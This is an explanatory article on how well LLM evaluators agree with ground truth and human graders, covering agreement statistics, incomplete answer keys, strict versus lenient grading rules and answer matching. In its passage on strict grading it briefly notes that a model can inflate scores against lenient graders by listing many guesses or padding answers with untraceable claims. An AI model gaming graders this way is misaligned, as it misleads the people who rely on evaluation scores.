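# How reliable LLM evaluators are against ground truth and human judgment, and when a reasonable answer should count as correct

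## What an LLM evaluator does and what it is checked against

An LLM evaluator, also called an LLM judge, is a language model prompted to grade or compare the outputs of other models. Human raters or simple string-matching programs used to do this work. Researchers use LLM evaluators to score benchmarks, and developers use them to filter training data. How much to trust their grades depends on what the grades are checked against, because a grade can match human judgment and still be wrong.

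Suppose a biology test contains the item "Name a structure that eukaryotic cells have and bacteria lack". Eukaryotic cells include those of plants, animals and fungi. The only reference answer in the key is "the nucleus". Three models answer "a membrane-enclosed compartment that holds the DNA", "mitochondria" and "ribosomes". The first answer paraphrases the reference. The second differs from the reference, but any biology teacher would accept it. The third is wrong because bacteria also have ribosomes. A program that searches for the word "nucleus" rejects all three. A language model given the question and the key will usually accept the paraphrase and reject "ribosomes", but whether it accepts "mitochondria" depends on the grading instructions in its prompt.

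*Cortex* (2026), a paper on moving information from a model's context into its weights, includes a typical grading prompt. The prompt gives the evaluator a question, a "gold target" and a predicted answer, and the evaluator assigns one of two grades. The prompt starts with worked examples, such as a question about the names of Barack Obama's children, for which "sasha and malia obama" counts as correct but "Malia" alone and "Malia, Sasha, and Susan" do not. The prompt in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) adds a list of other acceptable answers, each of which earns full credit. The second biology response would pass if "mitochondria" were on such a list.

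Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) formalize the difference between answer matching and reference-free judging in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. Let A be the set of all correct answers to a question, here called the acceptable-answer set. Grading a response R means deciding whether R belongs to A. In answer matching, the evaluator receives a reference answer a and decides only whether R means the same as a. In reference-free judging, it receives only the question and the response and must decide whether R is in A. If a question has a single correct answer, paraphrases aside, and the reference answer is right, the correct grade is the same in both tasks. The grades differ on the biology item, where a perfect matcher rejects "mitochondria" but a perfect reference-free judge accepts it.

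### The common forms, and why they spread

Automatic metrics older than LLM evaluators, such as BLEU and ROUGE, score a text by the words it shares with a reference text. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in the survey *From Generation to Judgment*, report that these metrics perform poorly on open-ended writing, where good outputs may share few words with the reference. In a short-answer example from *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), the answer key reads "Federal Bureau of Investigation" and a model writes "the FBI". A language model recognizes that the two are equivalent, while string-matching rules miss some variants like this and accept some wrong answers.

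People would recognize it too, but they are slow. *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a benchmark of exam questions, needed verdicts on 95,072 responses to just 227 of its items. Human graders took roughly a minute per response in one of Chandak and colleagues' datasets, and at that pace these verdicts would take nearly 1,600 hours.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, described three ways to set up the task:

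- **Single-answer grading.** The evaluator scores one response, for instance on a scale of ten. This is cheap, but small differences between good responses may vanish, and scores can shift when the evaluator model changes.
- **Pairwise comparison.** The evaluator sees two responses to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models: ten models make 45 pairs, a hundred make 4,950.
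- **Reference-guided grading.** The prompt also contains a solution. Answer matching is the narrow version of this form, in which equivalence to the reference is the only thing at issue.

A small test on mathematics shows why a reference helps. With the default prompt, GPT-4 graded an incorrect answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials, including on problems it could solve when asked separately. When the researchers had GPT-4 solve each problem first and included its solution in the grading prompt as a reference, the count fell to 3 of 20. The wrong answers it was grading had apparently misled it. The drop is large, but twenty trials on ten questions are too few to estimate the rate precisely.

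According to *KCSAT-ML*, the standard practice in recent evaluation work is to give the evaluator the gold answer and ask only whether a response is correct. Open-ended tasks seldom have an answer key, so evaluators still usually grade a single response or compare two.

### The MT-Bench study

The same 2023 paper did much to establish the practice. Its benchmark, MT-Bench, has 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, including writing, roleplay and coding. Six models answered the questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers. GPT-4 also judged each pair, in both orders. If its preference changed with the order, the researchers recorded a tie.

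On first-turn answers, when neither side called a tie, GPT-4 and a human chose the same winner 85% of the time, and two humans did so 81% of the time. The paper's headline of over 80% agreement, "the same level of agreement between humans", is based on these figures, which cover only 859 of 1,343 votes because ties are excluded. With ties included, GPT-4 matched a human 66% of the time and two humans matched each other 63% of the time, against 33% for random guessing among three verdicts. GPT-4 therefore did about as well as a second human with or without ties, but a second human was not a very demanding benchmark once ties were included.

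The researchers also showed people GPT-4's judgment when it differed from their own. People called it reasonable 75% of the time and were willing to change their choice 34% of the time. GPT-4 gives reasons with its verdicts, so some of these responses may be due to persuasion.

### Ground truth, the human gold standard and the reference answer

MT-Bench measured how often LLM evaluators agreed with people's preferences. When the task is to write an engaging travel blog post about Hawaii, no fact determines which of two posts is correct, so people's verdicts are the natural standard. By contrast, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) includes JudgeBench, a test set whose labels record objective correctness. An evaluator's agreement rate on one kind of label is weak evidence of its rate on the other.

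Ground truth is what is actually correct, regardless of what the answer key contains or what raters believe. The human gold standard is the set of grades from human raters, usually several combined, that an evaluation treats as correct. The reference answer is the one in the answer key. The three mostly coincide in a good benchmark of factual questions, so it is easy to forget that they are different.

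The reference doesn't match the truth when it is incomplete, as with the mitochondria, or contains an error or an outdated fact. Human labels can also be wrong. If every rater wrongly believes that bacteria have no ribosomes, they will all accept the third response, and their perfect agreement will make the labels look accurate. Artstein and Poesio explain in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that labels can't be valid unless raters are consistent, but consistency doesn't guarantee validity because two observers may share a prejudice.

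Someone must also decide how to combine the human labels into a single verdict, and that choice can change how often an evaluator appears to agree with people. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, cites a study in which the same evaluator agreed with at least one expert at a rate of 0.83 and with the majority of experts at a rate of 0.51.

Whether human labels differ from the reference answer depends largely on what the raters were shown. Raters who see only the biology question will accept "mitochondria", but many studies also give raters the reference answers. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) tested evaluators on trivia questions and told their human graders to accept an answer if it was equivalent to one of the references. If the only reference is "the nucleus", graders following that instruction must reject "mitochondria", even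 if they know better. Their labels therefore apply the reference answers, and an evaluator that agreed with them perfectly would reproduce any gaps in those answers.

Chandak and colleagues' human graders also worked from answer keys, but they rated whether each question was specific enough to answer without multiple-choice options and whether it had a unique answer too. The comparison included only questions that met both conditions, which left 126 of the 198 in GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. If the key is correct, a response that differs from it can fairly count as wrong on those 126 questions, but often not on the other 72.

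### Two senses of "reasonable"

A reasonable answer is one that a competent person could defend as answering the question, even if it differs from the reference. "Mitochondria" is reasonable and also correct. The problem is that the answer key is too narrow, and adding more acceptable answers fixes it.

Suppose a fourth model responds "chloroplasts", which plants and algae have but animals and fungi lack. One rater accepts the response because chloroplasts occur in eukaryotic cells and not in bacteria. Another rejects it because the item asked what eukaryotic cells have, and most kinds of eukaryote have no chloroplasts. Both raters know the biology but read the question differently, and each could defend the grade. Adding "chloroplasts" to the key would settle the disagreement only by adopting the first rater's reading.

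*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies cases in which several ratings of one output are defensible. The final version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, calls this rating indeterminacy. It is common when the criterion is vague. For example, raters may reasonably differ on whether a long response is more helpful, or whether a phrase is toxic outside the culture it comes from.

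The rating format determines whether such cases are visible in the data. A forced-choice rating makes the rater pick exactly one option, yes or no. A response-set rating lets the rater mark every reasonable option, so the record can be "yes", "no" or "both". Suppose two raters would each mark "both" for the chloroplasts. Under forced choice, one may pick yes and the other no, and the data then contain a disagreement between two people who hold the same view. A yes from the evaluator counts as correct against one rater and as an error against the other, a difference unrelated to the evaluator's ability.

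### Counting errors and agreement

Most evaluator studies still use one label per answer, and the basic measures assume a single label. An evaluator makes a false acceptance when it marks a wrong answer correct, and a false rejection when it marks a correct answer wrong. All 14 of GPT-4's failures on the mathematics questions were false acceptances, while an evaluator that marks "the FBI" wrong makes a false rejection.

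*KCSAT-ML* checks GPT-5, the evaluator for its benchmark, against a fixed rule on 70,431 responses whose whole-number answers the rule could recover and grade. GPT-5 accepted 351 responses that the rule rejected and rejected 132 that the rule accepted. The paper concludes that there is no systematic tendency in either direction, but GPT-5 was more than twice as likely to be lenient as strict when it disagreed with the rule. These disagreements affected under 1% of the responses.

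For a case small enough to work by hand, let an evaluator and a human each grade the same 100 answers:

| | Human accepts | Human rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Evaluator accepts** | 70 | 5 | 75 |
| **Evaluator rejects** | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| **Total** | 80 | 20 | 100 |

If the human labels are right, the evaluator accepted 5 of the 20 wrong answers, a false acceptance rate of 25%, and rejected 10 of the 80 correct ones, a false rejection rate of 12.5%. The model under test would score 75% by the evaluator's grades and 80% by the human's. These scores differ by only 5 points, even though the evaluator misgraded 15 answers, because the false acceptances and false rejections partly cancel.

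Raw agreement is the share of answers on which the two graders give the same verdict, which here is (70 + 15) / 100, or 85%. This figure overstates how well the evaluator grades, because a program that accepted every answer without reading it would agree with this human 80% of the time. Chandak and colleagues add that guessing inflates the figure, since an evaluator that can grade 60% of responses correctly and flips a coin on the rest will reach 80%.

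Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how much agreement two graders would reach if they kept their own acceptance rates but their verdicts were unrelated. In the table the evaluator accepts 75% and the human 80%. By luck alone, both would accept 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60 of the answers and both would reject 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05, so chance agreement is 0.65. Kappa is then the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the graders achieved:

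kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) ≈ 0.57

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The program that accepts everything scores 0 because its 80% raw agreement equals the agreement expected by chance.

Because chance agreement depends on how common each label is, the same raw agreement can mean quite different things. In an example that Artstein and Poesio discuss, 95% of items belong to one category, so chance agreement is 90.5%, and two raters who agree on 90% of items do worse than chance. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests models for undesirable conduct, reports 86.7% raw agreement between its evaluator and human raters, with a kappa of 0.71. That implies chance agreement of about 54%, well below the 65% in the table, so nearly the same raw agreement gives a much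 higher kappa. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found that recent evaluators with 85% raw agreement have a kappa of about 0.48, though the raw figure excludes comparisons that people called ties.

Scott's pi uses the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. It assumes that both graders accept at their average rate, here 77.5%. Chance agreement is then 0.775² + 0.225² ≈ 0.651, and pi is 0.570, compared with a kappa of 0.571. Pi never exceeds kappa, and the two are equal when both graders accept at the same rate.

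The choice between kappa and pi matters more when an evaluator accepts far more or far fewer answers than human graders do. The program that accepts everything has a kappa of 0 but a pi of about −0.11, because pi also penalizes the difference in acceptance rates. Thakur and colleagues switched from kappa to pi because kappa treats a grader's overall leniency as part of the chance baseline, and a test of evaluators should detect leniency as a fault. In their trivia study, the small model Llama-3 8B agreed with human graders on well over 80% of answers but had a pi of only 0.59.

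## Deciding which answers count as correct

Before grading a response, someone has to decide which answers belong in the acceptable-answer set. The reference answer is usually one member of that set. For "What is the chemical symbol for gold?", the set contains "Au" and rewordings of it, so a one-line key describes it fully. For "Name three cities in Europe", the set contains every trio of European cities. Even if Europe had only 100 cities, there would be 161,700 trios, and the key "Paris, Rome, Madrid" would list just one.

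*How Correct Is Your Answer?* (Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues, 2026) uses the cities question to introduce eight classes of answer, defined by how a response relates to the reference and the question. It ranks the classes from 6 at the top to 0 at the bottom but sets no pass mark, and it lets users reorder neighboring classes to suit an application.

*Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022) proposes an older rule that gives a yes or no verdict. A response can stand in for the reference if it leaves out no relevant information and adds nothing misleading or excessively superfluous. Roughly, the response must entail the relevant part of the reference, meaning that if the response is true, that part must be true too. One answer may be able to replace another under this rule even if the reverse doesn't hold.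 For example, the reference answer to a question about which acquired condition results in immunodeficiency is "HIV/AIDS", and raters accepted "HIV/AIDS, or the use of immunosuppressive medication" as an improvement. If the longer answer were the reference, "HIV/AIDS" alone would fail because it leaves out the medication.

Thakur and colleagues added similar details to their instruction to accept any response equivalent to the reference. A response fails if it is less specific than the reference, such as "December" when the reference is "December 20". Wordiness and extra information don't count against a response, as long as the extra information is true.

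If the key reads "Paris, Rome, Madrid", the three schemes come out like this:

| Class | Example response | Rank in Yotkova and colleagues | Rule of Bulian and colleagues | Guidelines of Thakur and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Paris, Rome, Madrid | 6 | Accept | Accept |
| Equivalent | Rome, Madrid and the French capital | 6 | Accept | Accept |
| Alternative-correct | Berlin, Vienna, Oslo | 6 | Reject | Reject |
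| Overinclusive-valid | Paris, Rome and Madrid, all of them capitals | 5 | Accept unless the extra is excessive | Accept |
| Partial | Paris and Rome | 4 | Reject | Reject |
| Overinclusive-invalid | Paris, Rome, Madrid and Cairo | 2 | Reject | Reject |
| Invalid | Cairo, Lima, Tokyo | 1 | Reject | Reject |
| Contradictory | Europe has no cities | 0 | Reject | Reject |

The two pass-or-fail rules differ only in how they treat padding. Both reject "Berlin, Vienna, Oslo", though it is a perfect answer, just as answer matching rejects "mitochondria" on the biology item. Rejecting such answers is a serious fault on an open question. It did less harm in the work of Bulian and colleagues, whose questions came with a Wikipedia passage that narrowed what could count as an answer.

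Automatic metrics that rely on entailment share the fault. Yotkova and colleagues built one called CAP, which turns the reference and the response into full statements and estimates whether each entails the other, contradicts it or does neither. The score in each direction is

D = P(entails) + 0.3 × P(neither)

and the two directions combine as

CAP = 0.85 × D(reference → response) + 0.15 × D(response → reference)

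A statement about Berlin, Vienna and Oslo neither entails nor contradicts one about Paris, Rome and Madrid, so even a perfect entailment model would give D = 0.3 in both directions, and CAP would be 0.3 out of 1. GPT-4o's alternative-correct answers averaged 0.32, slightly below the 0.36 average for its partial answers. To recognize the Berlin answer as correct, a grader has to know that Berlin is in Europe, and the reference doesn't contain that fact.

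### Rulings on the harder cases

Whether a response means the same as the reference can depend on the question. Bulian and colleagues give the example of the reference "secondary school teachers" and the response "secondary school", which are equivalent only because the question asks what types of teachers are retiring. Shared words are a poor guide to equivalence. "P is not equal to NP" and "NP is not equal to co-NP" are different claims in complexity theory, but they score 0.84 out of 1 on a standard word-overlap measure. The study's raters compared over 17,000 responses with references that were not exact matches, and judged 55% of the pairs equivalent.

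When a response is less specific than the reference, whether it is precise enough should depend on the question. *CFMatch* (Li, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) adapted its grading rules from human quiz competitions. Under these rules, "Europe" is wrong for the location of the Eiffel Tower if the reference is "France", but "1945" is correct when the reference is "Sep 2, 1945" because the question asked what year World War II ended. A grader who measured precision by the reference, as the December example suggests, would mark "1945" wrong. Responses that are more specific than the reference are easier to judge. "August 3, 2009" is correct when the reference is "2009", as long as the full date is right.

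One question in Thakur and colleagues' paper asks for the five monarchs of the House of Tudor, excluding Lady Jane Grey. Their example of an under-specified answer is "Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth", which lacks three of the numerals. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98% of answers that named a wrong person or thing but only 34% of under-specified ones, and Thakur and colleagues count the rest as failures of the evaluator. Yet the Tudors had only one ruling Edward, one Mary and one Elizabeth, so the question supplies the missing numerals, much as "teachers" did above. At least some of this apparent leniency may be a reasonable reading of the question.

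An answer that adds true information should count as correct unless the additions make the answer hard to find. An answer that adds false information should fail. Yotkova and colleagues rank such answers below partial ones, so "Paris and Rome" ranks above "Paris, Rome, Madrid and Cairo". That order makes sense if someone will act on the answer, since a missing city is easier to notice than a wrong one. An answer that contradicts the answer key should also fail, unless the key is wrong.

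### How far the rule moves scores and rankings

In 2023, short factual answers were usually graded by exact matching, which accepts a response only if it is identical to a reference answer after minor clean-up. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, measured the correct answers this rule missed. They ran 12 systems on 301 questions from the popular Natural Questions benchmark. Two graders, who could use a search engine, judged every distinct answer without knowing which ones were reference answers. A third grader settled disagreements.

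The graders accepted 493 answers that exact matching had rejected. Of these, 50.3% were semantically equivalent to the reference answer, such as a full sentence giving 1995 as the year when the reference is "1995". Another 20.6% were answers to list questions with incomplete reference answers, and 15.0% differed from the reference in specificity, such as "1960" for "July 4, 1960". The other 14% were due to ambiguous questions or wrong reference answers.

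The corrected scores changed the systems' ranking. Without worked examples in its prompt, InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, rose from 12.6% to 71.4% and moved from last place to a tie for fourth. With examples, it rose from 33.9% to 75.8% and took first place. The previous leader, a system that searches Wikipedia before answering, gained only 20 points.

Half of those misses were paraphrases, which language models are good at recognizing. Used as an evaluator, GPT-4 accepted 72% of the 493 answers that exact matching had missed, but only about half of those to list questions. Better evaluators therefore handle much of the variation in wording, but they still need instructions on which answers to accept.

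The human labels from Yotkova and colleagues make it possible to see what each choice is worth. Two annotators shared the work of sorting 999 answers from each of three models into the eight classes. Adding the classes one at a time gives these accuracies:

| Classes that count as correct | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact only | 11.1% | 8.4% | 4.8% |
| + equivalent | 37.9% | 31.6% | 34.4% |
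| + true additions | 59.3% | 43.0% | 57.0% |
| + different correct answers | 82.8% | 53.3% | 81.2% |
| + partial answers | 86.5% | 78.4% | 88.5% |

GPT-4o leads Gemini by 6 points if only exact and equivalent answers count, by nearly 30 if all fully correct answers count, and by 8 if partial answers count as well. Gemini gave 251 partial answers, far more than the other models, while GPT-4o gave 37. In the last row, Qwen, a much smaller model, beats GPT-4o by only 20 answers, which could be chance.

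These swings are probably larger than on most benchmarks. The questions came from multiple-choice tests, and without the options many of them have more correct answers than their writers intended. Also, only one annotator labeled each answer.

The scoring rule still matters for much stronger models. *SAGE-QA* (Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 10,000 reading-comprehension items, about half of which the benchmark labels unanswerable from the passage. Under exact matching, Gemini led by 86.66 to 85.21. When an LLM evaluator also gave credit for matching the meaning of a reference answer, Claude led by 92.81 to 91.67. When the evaluator instead checked the mismatched answers against the passage, without seeing the answer key, the models nearly tied, with 98.02 for Gemini and 97.96 for Claude.

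### The case for strict grading

Two laboratories that score the same answers with a strict rule, such as the same string comparison, will get identical results, even years apart. If any reasonable answer counts as correct, a person or a model has to decide what is reasonable, and either may decide differently next time. Readers of a published score would then have to trust judgments that they can't repeat.

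Strictness also makes a test harder to game. If a grader accepts anything that includes a correct answer, a model can raise its score by listing several candidates or writing at length. Long answers do fool lenient graders. Kamalloo and colleagues examined 86 InstructGPT answers that people had rejected and found that 47 contained claims they could not trace to a source. As evaluators, InstructGPT accepted 30 of those 47 answers and GPT-4 accepted nine.

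Some tasks have only one acceptable answer. A program that expects a date in a fixed format will fail on "early December", and a nurse who needs a dose can't use a range. Lenient grading on these tasks would give a model credit for output that nobody can use.

A strict rule can rank models well even when its scores are far too low. Thakur and colleagues tested a rule that accepts a response only if it contains a reference answer word for word. The rule scored their nine models between 10 and 22 points lower than people did, but it put them in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.99 (1 would be identical). GPT-4 Turbo, as the judge, had a correlation of 0.98. Someone who only wanted to pick the better model could have used the cheaper string rule.

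### The case for accepting reasonable answers

That last result holds only when strict matching lowers every model's score by about the same amount, and often it doesn't. In the same study, the chat version of Llama-2 13B scored 0.25% under full exact matching and 56.5% under human grading. The gap was much smaller for the base version, which scored 56% under exact matching and 72.75% under human grading. The rank correlation between exact matching and human grading dropped to 0.67. In *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) also found that the grading method changed how systems ranked on Natural Questions. String matching put an older search-based system 1.3 points ahead of ChatGPT-3.5, while human graders put ChatGPT-3.5 ahead by 4.1 points.

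A more basic objection is that a key records one person's choice. Whoever wrote "Paris, Rome, Madrid" didn't mean to rule out Berlin. A grader who marks Berlin wrong is measuring how well the model guesses what the writer had in mind, which few people want to know. Such cases aren't rare, since correct alternatives made up 235 of GPT-4o's 999 answers in the data from Yotkova and colleagues. The rule is reproducible, but that helps little because it makes the same mistake every time.

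The worry about gaming is a good reason to be strict about additions, but little reason to reject alternatives. A rule can accept Berlin and still fail any response that contains a false claim or lists ten cities when the question asks for three. The string rule from the trivia study does the opposite. It rejects good answers that are worded differently from the reference, but would accept a response that lists all twelve months whenever the reference is "December".

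On balance, the argument for accepting reasonable answers is stronger when the score is meant to measure what a model knows, and the argument for strictness is stronger when the format or exact value is part of the task. Both approaches have drawbacks, and their severity depends on the kind of question.

### Ambiguous questions, lists, numbers and advice

Wang and colleagues include the question "where do the greasers live in the outsiders?", about a gang in a novel by S. E. Hinton. The answer key gives "Tulsa, Oklahoma". GPT-3.5 answered that they live in a poor part of town called the East Side, and the human grader marked this wrong. Anyone who has read the book could defend that answer. Strict grading here tests whether the model guesses that the question writer wanted a city. But a grader who accepts every defensible reading of the question will have trouble rejecting "in rundown houses",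 which is also true.

It is better to reword such a question ("In which city...?") or drop it, as Chandak and colleagues did when they kept only specific questions with a unique answer. If the question has to stay, a sensible test is whether the response would satisfy someone who sincerely wanted to know. For some questions, even that test requires more context. Kamalloo and colleagues mention one that asks when the next episode of a television series airs, which depends on the day someone asks.

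Whether an incomplete list should count as correct depends on whether the question asks for all the members or just some. The Tudor question asks for all five monarchs, so a response with only four should be marked wrong. "What is an example of a government monopoly in the United States?" asks for any one, and the United States Postal Service is a correct answer that the key omitted. A grader can handle such questions only by checking whether each thing named belongs on the list, which takes knowledge from outside the key. The grader also needs to limit how many things a response may name, because otherwise a model could list twenty guesses to improve its chances of including a correct one.

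Compromise is easiest with numbers, because a tolerance can be specified as exactly as a string. The answer key stores a value v and a tolerance t, and a response r passes if |r − v| ≤ t once both are in the same unit. Converting units makes "0.5–1.4 m" match "50–140 cm", as it should under any rule. The graders in Kamalloo and colleagues' study accepted "about 3.99 degrees" against "3.97 degrees", and a 1% tolerance would too, since the values differ by half a percent. The graders also treated "1524" and "the 16th century" as a match, which is hard to justify unless the question asks only for the century.

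Reference answers that are ranges need their own rule. *CFMatch* rejects "18 feet" as the answer to how tall a giraffe can grow, because the reference is "16-20 feet" and the response must also be a range. Leaving this to the evaluator's discretion is risky. When the researchers had GPT-4 write and label training examples under their rules, it often treated "2008-2010" and "2010" as equivalent.

Advice is the hardest of the four, because nobody can list all the good answers in advance. In *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) collected fire-safety questions that people had sent to the South Korean government, and used the National Fire Agency's official replies as references. GPT-4o answered the questions and graded its own answers. Its grading instructions were to accept an answer if it was factually correct and "sufficiently comprehensive relative to the gold answer". Two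 of the researchers then graded the same answers, with the official replies and the relevant law to consult.

The evaluator and the humans both accepted 61.2% of the answers and both rejected 27.1%. Only the humans accepted another 10.8%, and only the evaluator accepted the remaining 0.9%. The model's measured accuracy is therefore 72.0% (61.2 + 10.8) by the human grades and 62.1% (61.2 + 0.9) by the evaluator's, almost 10 points lower because the evaluator was stricter.

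If the human grades are right, the false rejection rate is 10.8 / 72.0, or 15%, and the false acceptance rate is 0.9 / 28.0, or about 3%. The two graders agreed on 88.3% of answers, with a kappa of about 0.74. Nearly all the errors are false rejections, so they don't cancel out, and neither the agreement rate nor kappa shows this.

For example, the graders disagreed about GPT-4o's answer to a question about whether any places in an open-air vehicle ramp can go without fire detectors. The agency had replied that the ramp may fall under an exemption for places such as barns, where outside air flows through, and advised the person to discuss the details with the local fire station. GPT-4o listed eight kinds of exempt place, including that one. The humans accepted the list, but the evaluator rejected it.

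Chae and colleagues treat the rejection as the evaluator's mistake, and the list did contain the right exemption. But it also covered bathrooms and foundries, which have nothing to do with ramps, and left out the advice to consult the fire station. A grader following Bulian and colleagues' rule could fail the list for excessive extra material or for omitting something important. A grader following the trivia guidelines wouldn't penalize the extra items. So some of the 10-point gap may reflect different views of what good advice includes, and a better evaluator wouldn't remove that part.

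For questions like this, the practical approach is to list, before grading, the points an answer must make and the errors that make it incorrect. Here, an answer might have to name the airflow exemption without telling the owner that the ramp is certainly exempt. The advice to call the fire station could be required or optional, as long as the human graders and the evaluator follow the same rule.

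### Choosing a rule by what the score is for

The effect of any rule on a score is simple to write down. Let r be the share of all responses that are acceptable but that the rule rejects, and let a be the share that are unacceptable but that it accepts. Then

measured accuracy = true accuracy − r + a

With the human grades as the truth, the fire-safety figures give 72.0 − 10.8 + 0.9 = 62.1. For two models, the measured gap is

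measured gap = true gap − (r₁ − r₂) + (a₁ − a₂)

so errors distort a comparison only when they fall unequally on the two models.

If the score is meant to measure how often a model answers correctly, r and a should both be small. That means accepting every acceptable answer, including those the key omits, and rejecting false additions. A strict rule will understate the model's accuracy, and finding out by how much requires grading some of the rejected answers by hand.

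If the score only has to rank models, a strict rule that is easy to apply is fine as long as r and a are similar for all of them. People can check whether they are similar by grading a sample of each model's accepted and rejected answers. This would have revealed the problem with GPT-4o and Gemini, where counting only exact and equivalent answers gives r = 44.8% for GPT-4o and 21.6% for Gemini. That difference shrinks a true gap of 29.5 points to 6.3.

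When a grade decides what happens to an individual answer, such as whether it goes to a customer or into training data, accepting a wrong answer usually does more harm than rejecting a right one, so a strict evaluator is better. Humans agreed with 98.6% of the fire-safety evaluator's acceptances (61.2 / 62.1), but they would also have accepted 28% of the answers it rejected. It therefore works well as a filter, but it underestimates the share of correct answers.

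If a program will read the answer, the rule should accept exactly what the program accepts.

Many evaluations serve several of these uses at once, so it helps to record each answer's class as well as the final verdict. Each user can then decide which classes count as correct. The eight class counts for a model are enough to compute its score under every rule in the table above without regrading any answers.

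## Choosing between exact matching, grading against a reference and judging without one

There are five ways to apply a grading rule to a response. A program or a language model can compare the response with a reference answer. A language model can also judge the response without a reference, or check it against a list of criteria. If the response is something like code, a program can run it and test the result. These methods require different materials and produce different errors.

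### String and symbolic matching

A matching program needs a correct answer key and responses in a predictable form. It compares characters or words in text, and in mathematics it can compare values, so "1/2" passes when the reference is "0.5". It costs almost nothing to run and always gives the same response the same grade.

Models often don't answer in a predictable form. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) told 36 open models to end every response with "Final answer:" and the answer. A program extracted the answer and compared it with the key, using a rule suited to each of 15 benchmarks. The researchers used a language model's verdicts as the correct grades. That model saw the reference, and its verdicts agreed with 97.5% of 3,212 human labels.

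Sometimes the program couldn't find the answer. Llama-3 70B broke the format in over 60% of its mathematics responses, which was almost the entire reason its measured accuracy was 30 points too low. At other times the program found the answer but didn't recognize it as correct. Gemma-3 27B nearly always followed the format on questions about a passage, yet lost 29 points, largely because its answers were wordier than the references. Qwen-3 32B lost 24 points on multiple-choice questions and dropped 18 places among the 36 models.

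Similarity scores allow for more differences in wording than exact matching does, but they are poor at telling right from wrong, since a calculation with one wrong step still resembles the correct one. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested graders on pairs of responses, one correct and one incorrect. Choosing the response that shared more wording with the reference, as measured by ROUGE, gave a kappa of 0.26 with human graders. The best embedding model, which compares texts by meaning, reached 0.38. LLM evaluators given the same references ranged from 0.50 to 0.87.

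A small trained matcher falls between the two. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained a model with 210 million parameters on about a million graded responses. On a mathematics benchmark, it graded 93.7% of responses correctly, compared with 73.3% for the program, and took about a fifth of a second per response on a laptop processor. But the same language model labeled both the training and the test data, so some of the small model's accuracy may have come from learning to reproduce that model's grading tendencies.

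Multiple choice avoids the matching problem because the model only has to pick a letter, but the options can contain clues to the answer. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to pick the correct option without seeing the question. It scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test where guessing among ten options would give 10%. For example, one MMLU-Pro question asks for a change in entropy, and the correct option, "0", is the only one without a unit.

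### Answer matching

Answer matching still uses a reference, but a language model makes the comparison. Chandak and colleagues instructed the model to accept a response only if it covers everything in the reference. Extra detail is allowed, so the response "Labrador" matches the reference "dog", and numbers must agree to within 1%. They also told the model not to assess whether the response is correct.

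The researchers first tried this where a program could establish the truth. Qwen2.5-7B answered the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, and a symbolic checker graded its answers. They then measured how well other procedures agreed with the checker:

| Procedure | Scott's pi |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters) | 0.97 |
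| Reference-free judging by DeepSeek V3 | 0.72 |
| Tested model marks each option true or false separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Option to which the tested model assigns the highest probability | 0.07 |

The small matcher beat a judge that was almost 400 times larger but had no reference. Multiple choice did badly mainly because it gave the model credit for questions the model couldn't answer unaided. These false acceptances made up 85% of its errors. The true-or-false version got the model's overall accuracy nearly right, at about 50% compared with 52% from answer matching, but it misgraded many individual questions, and its pi was only 0.43.

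MATH doesn't need a language model as a grader because the checker already grades its answers. For answers in ordinary language, two of the researchers graded about 800 four-model responses each from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, comparing them with the answer key and using web searches and calculators. The larger recent matchers agreed with a human about as well as the two humans agreed with each other, and Qwen3-4B came close.

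Reference-free judges did clearly worse on both benchmarks. For DeepSeek V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini, over 80% of the errors were wrong answers accepted as correct, so a model graded this way would look better than it is. But the human graders worked from the answer key, so a judge that was right where the key was wrong would also have been counted as wrong.

Replacing multiple choice with answer matching also changed the rankings. Gemma-3 27B and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek R1's outputs fell considerably on MMLU-Pro. WizardLM 2 and Llama-4 Scout fell on GPQA-Diamond, while small commercial chat models such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to rise. Scores on GPQA-Diamond dropped by more than 20 points, and the best models reached only 60%. The choice of model to do the matching mattered much less, with no significant differences between the rankings under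 DeepSeek V3, Llama-4 Scout and Qwen3-4B.

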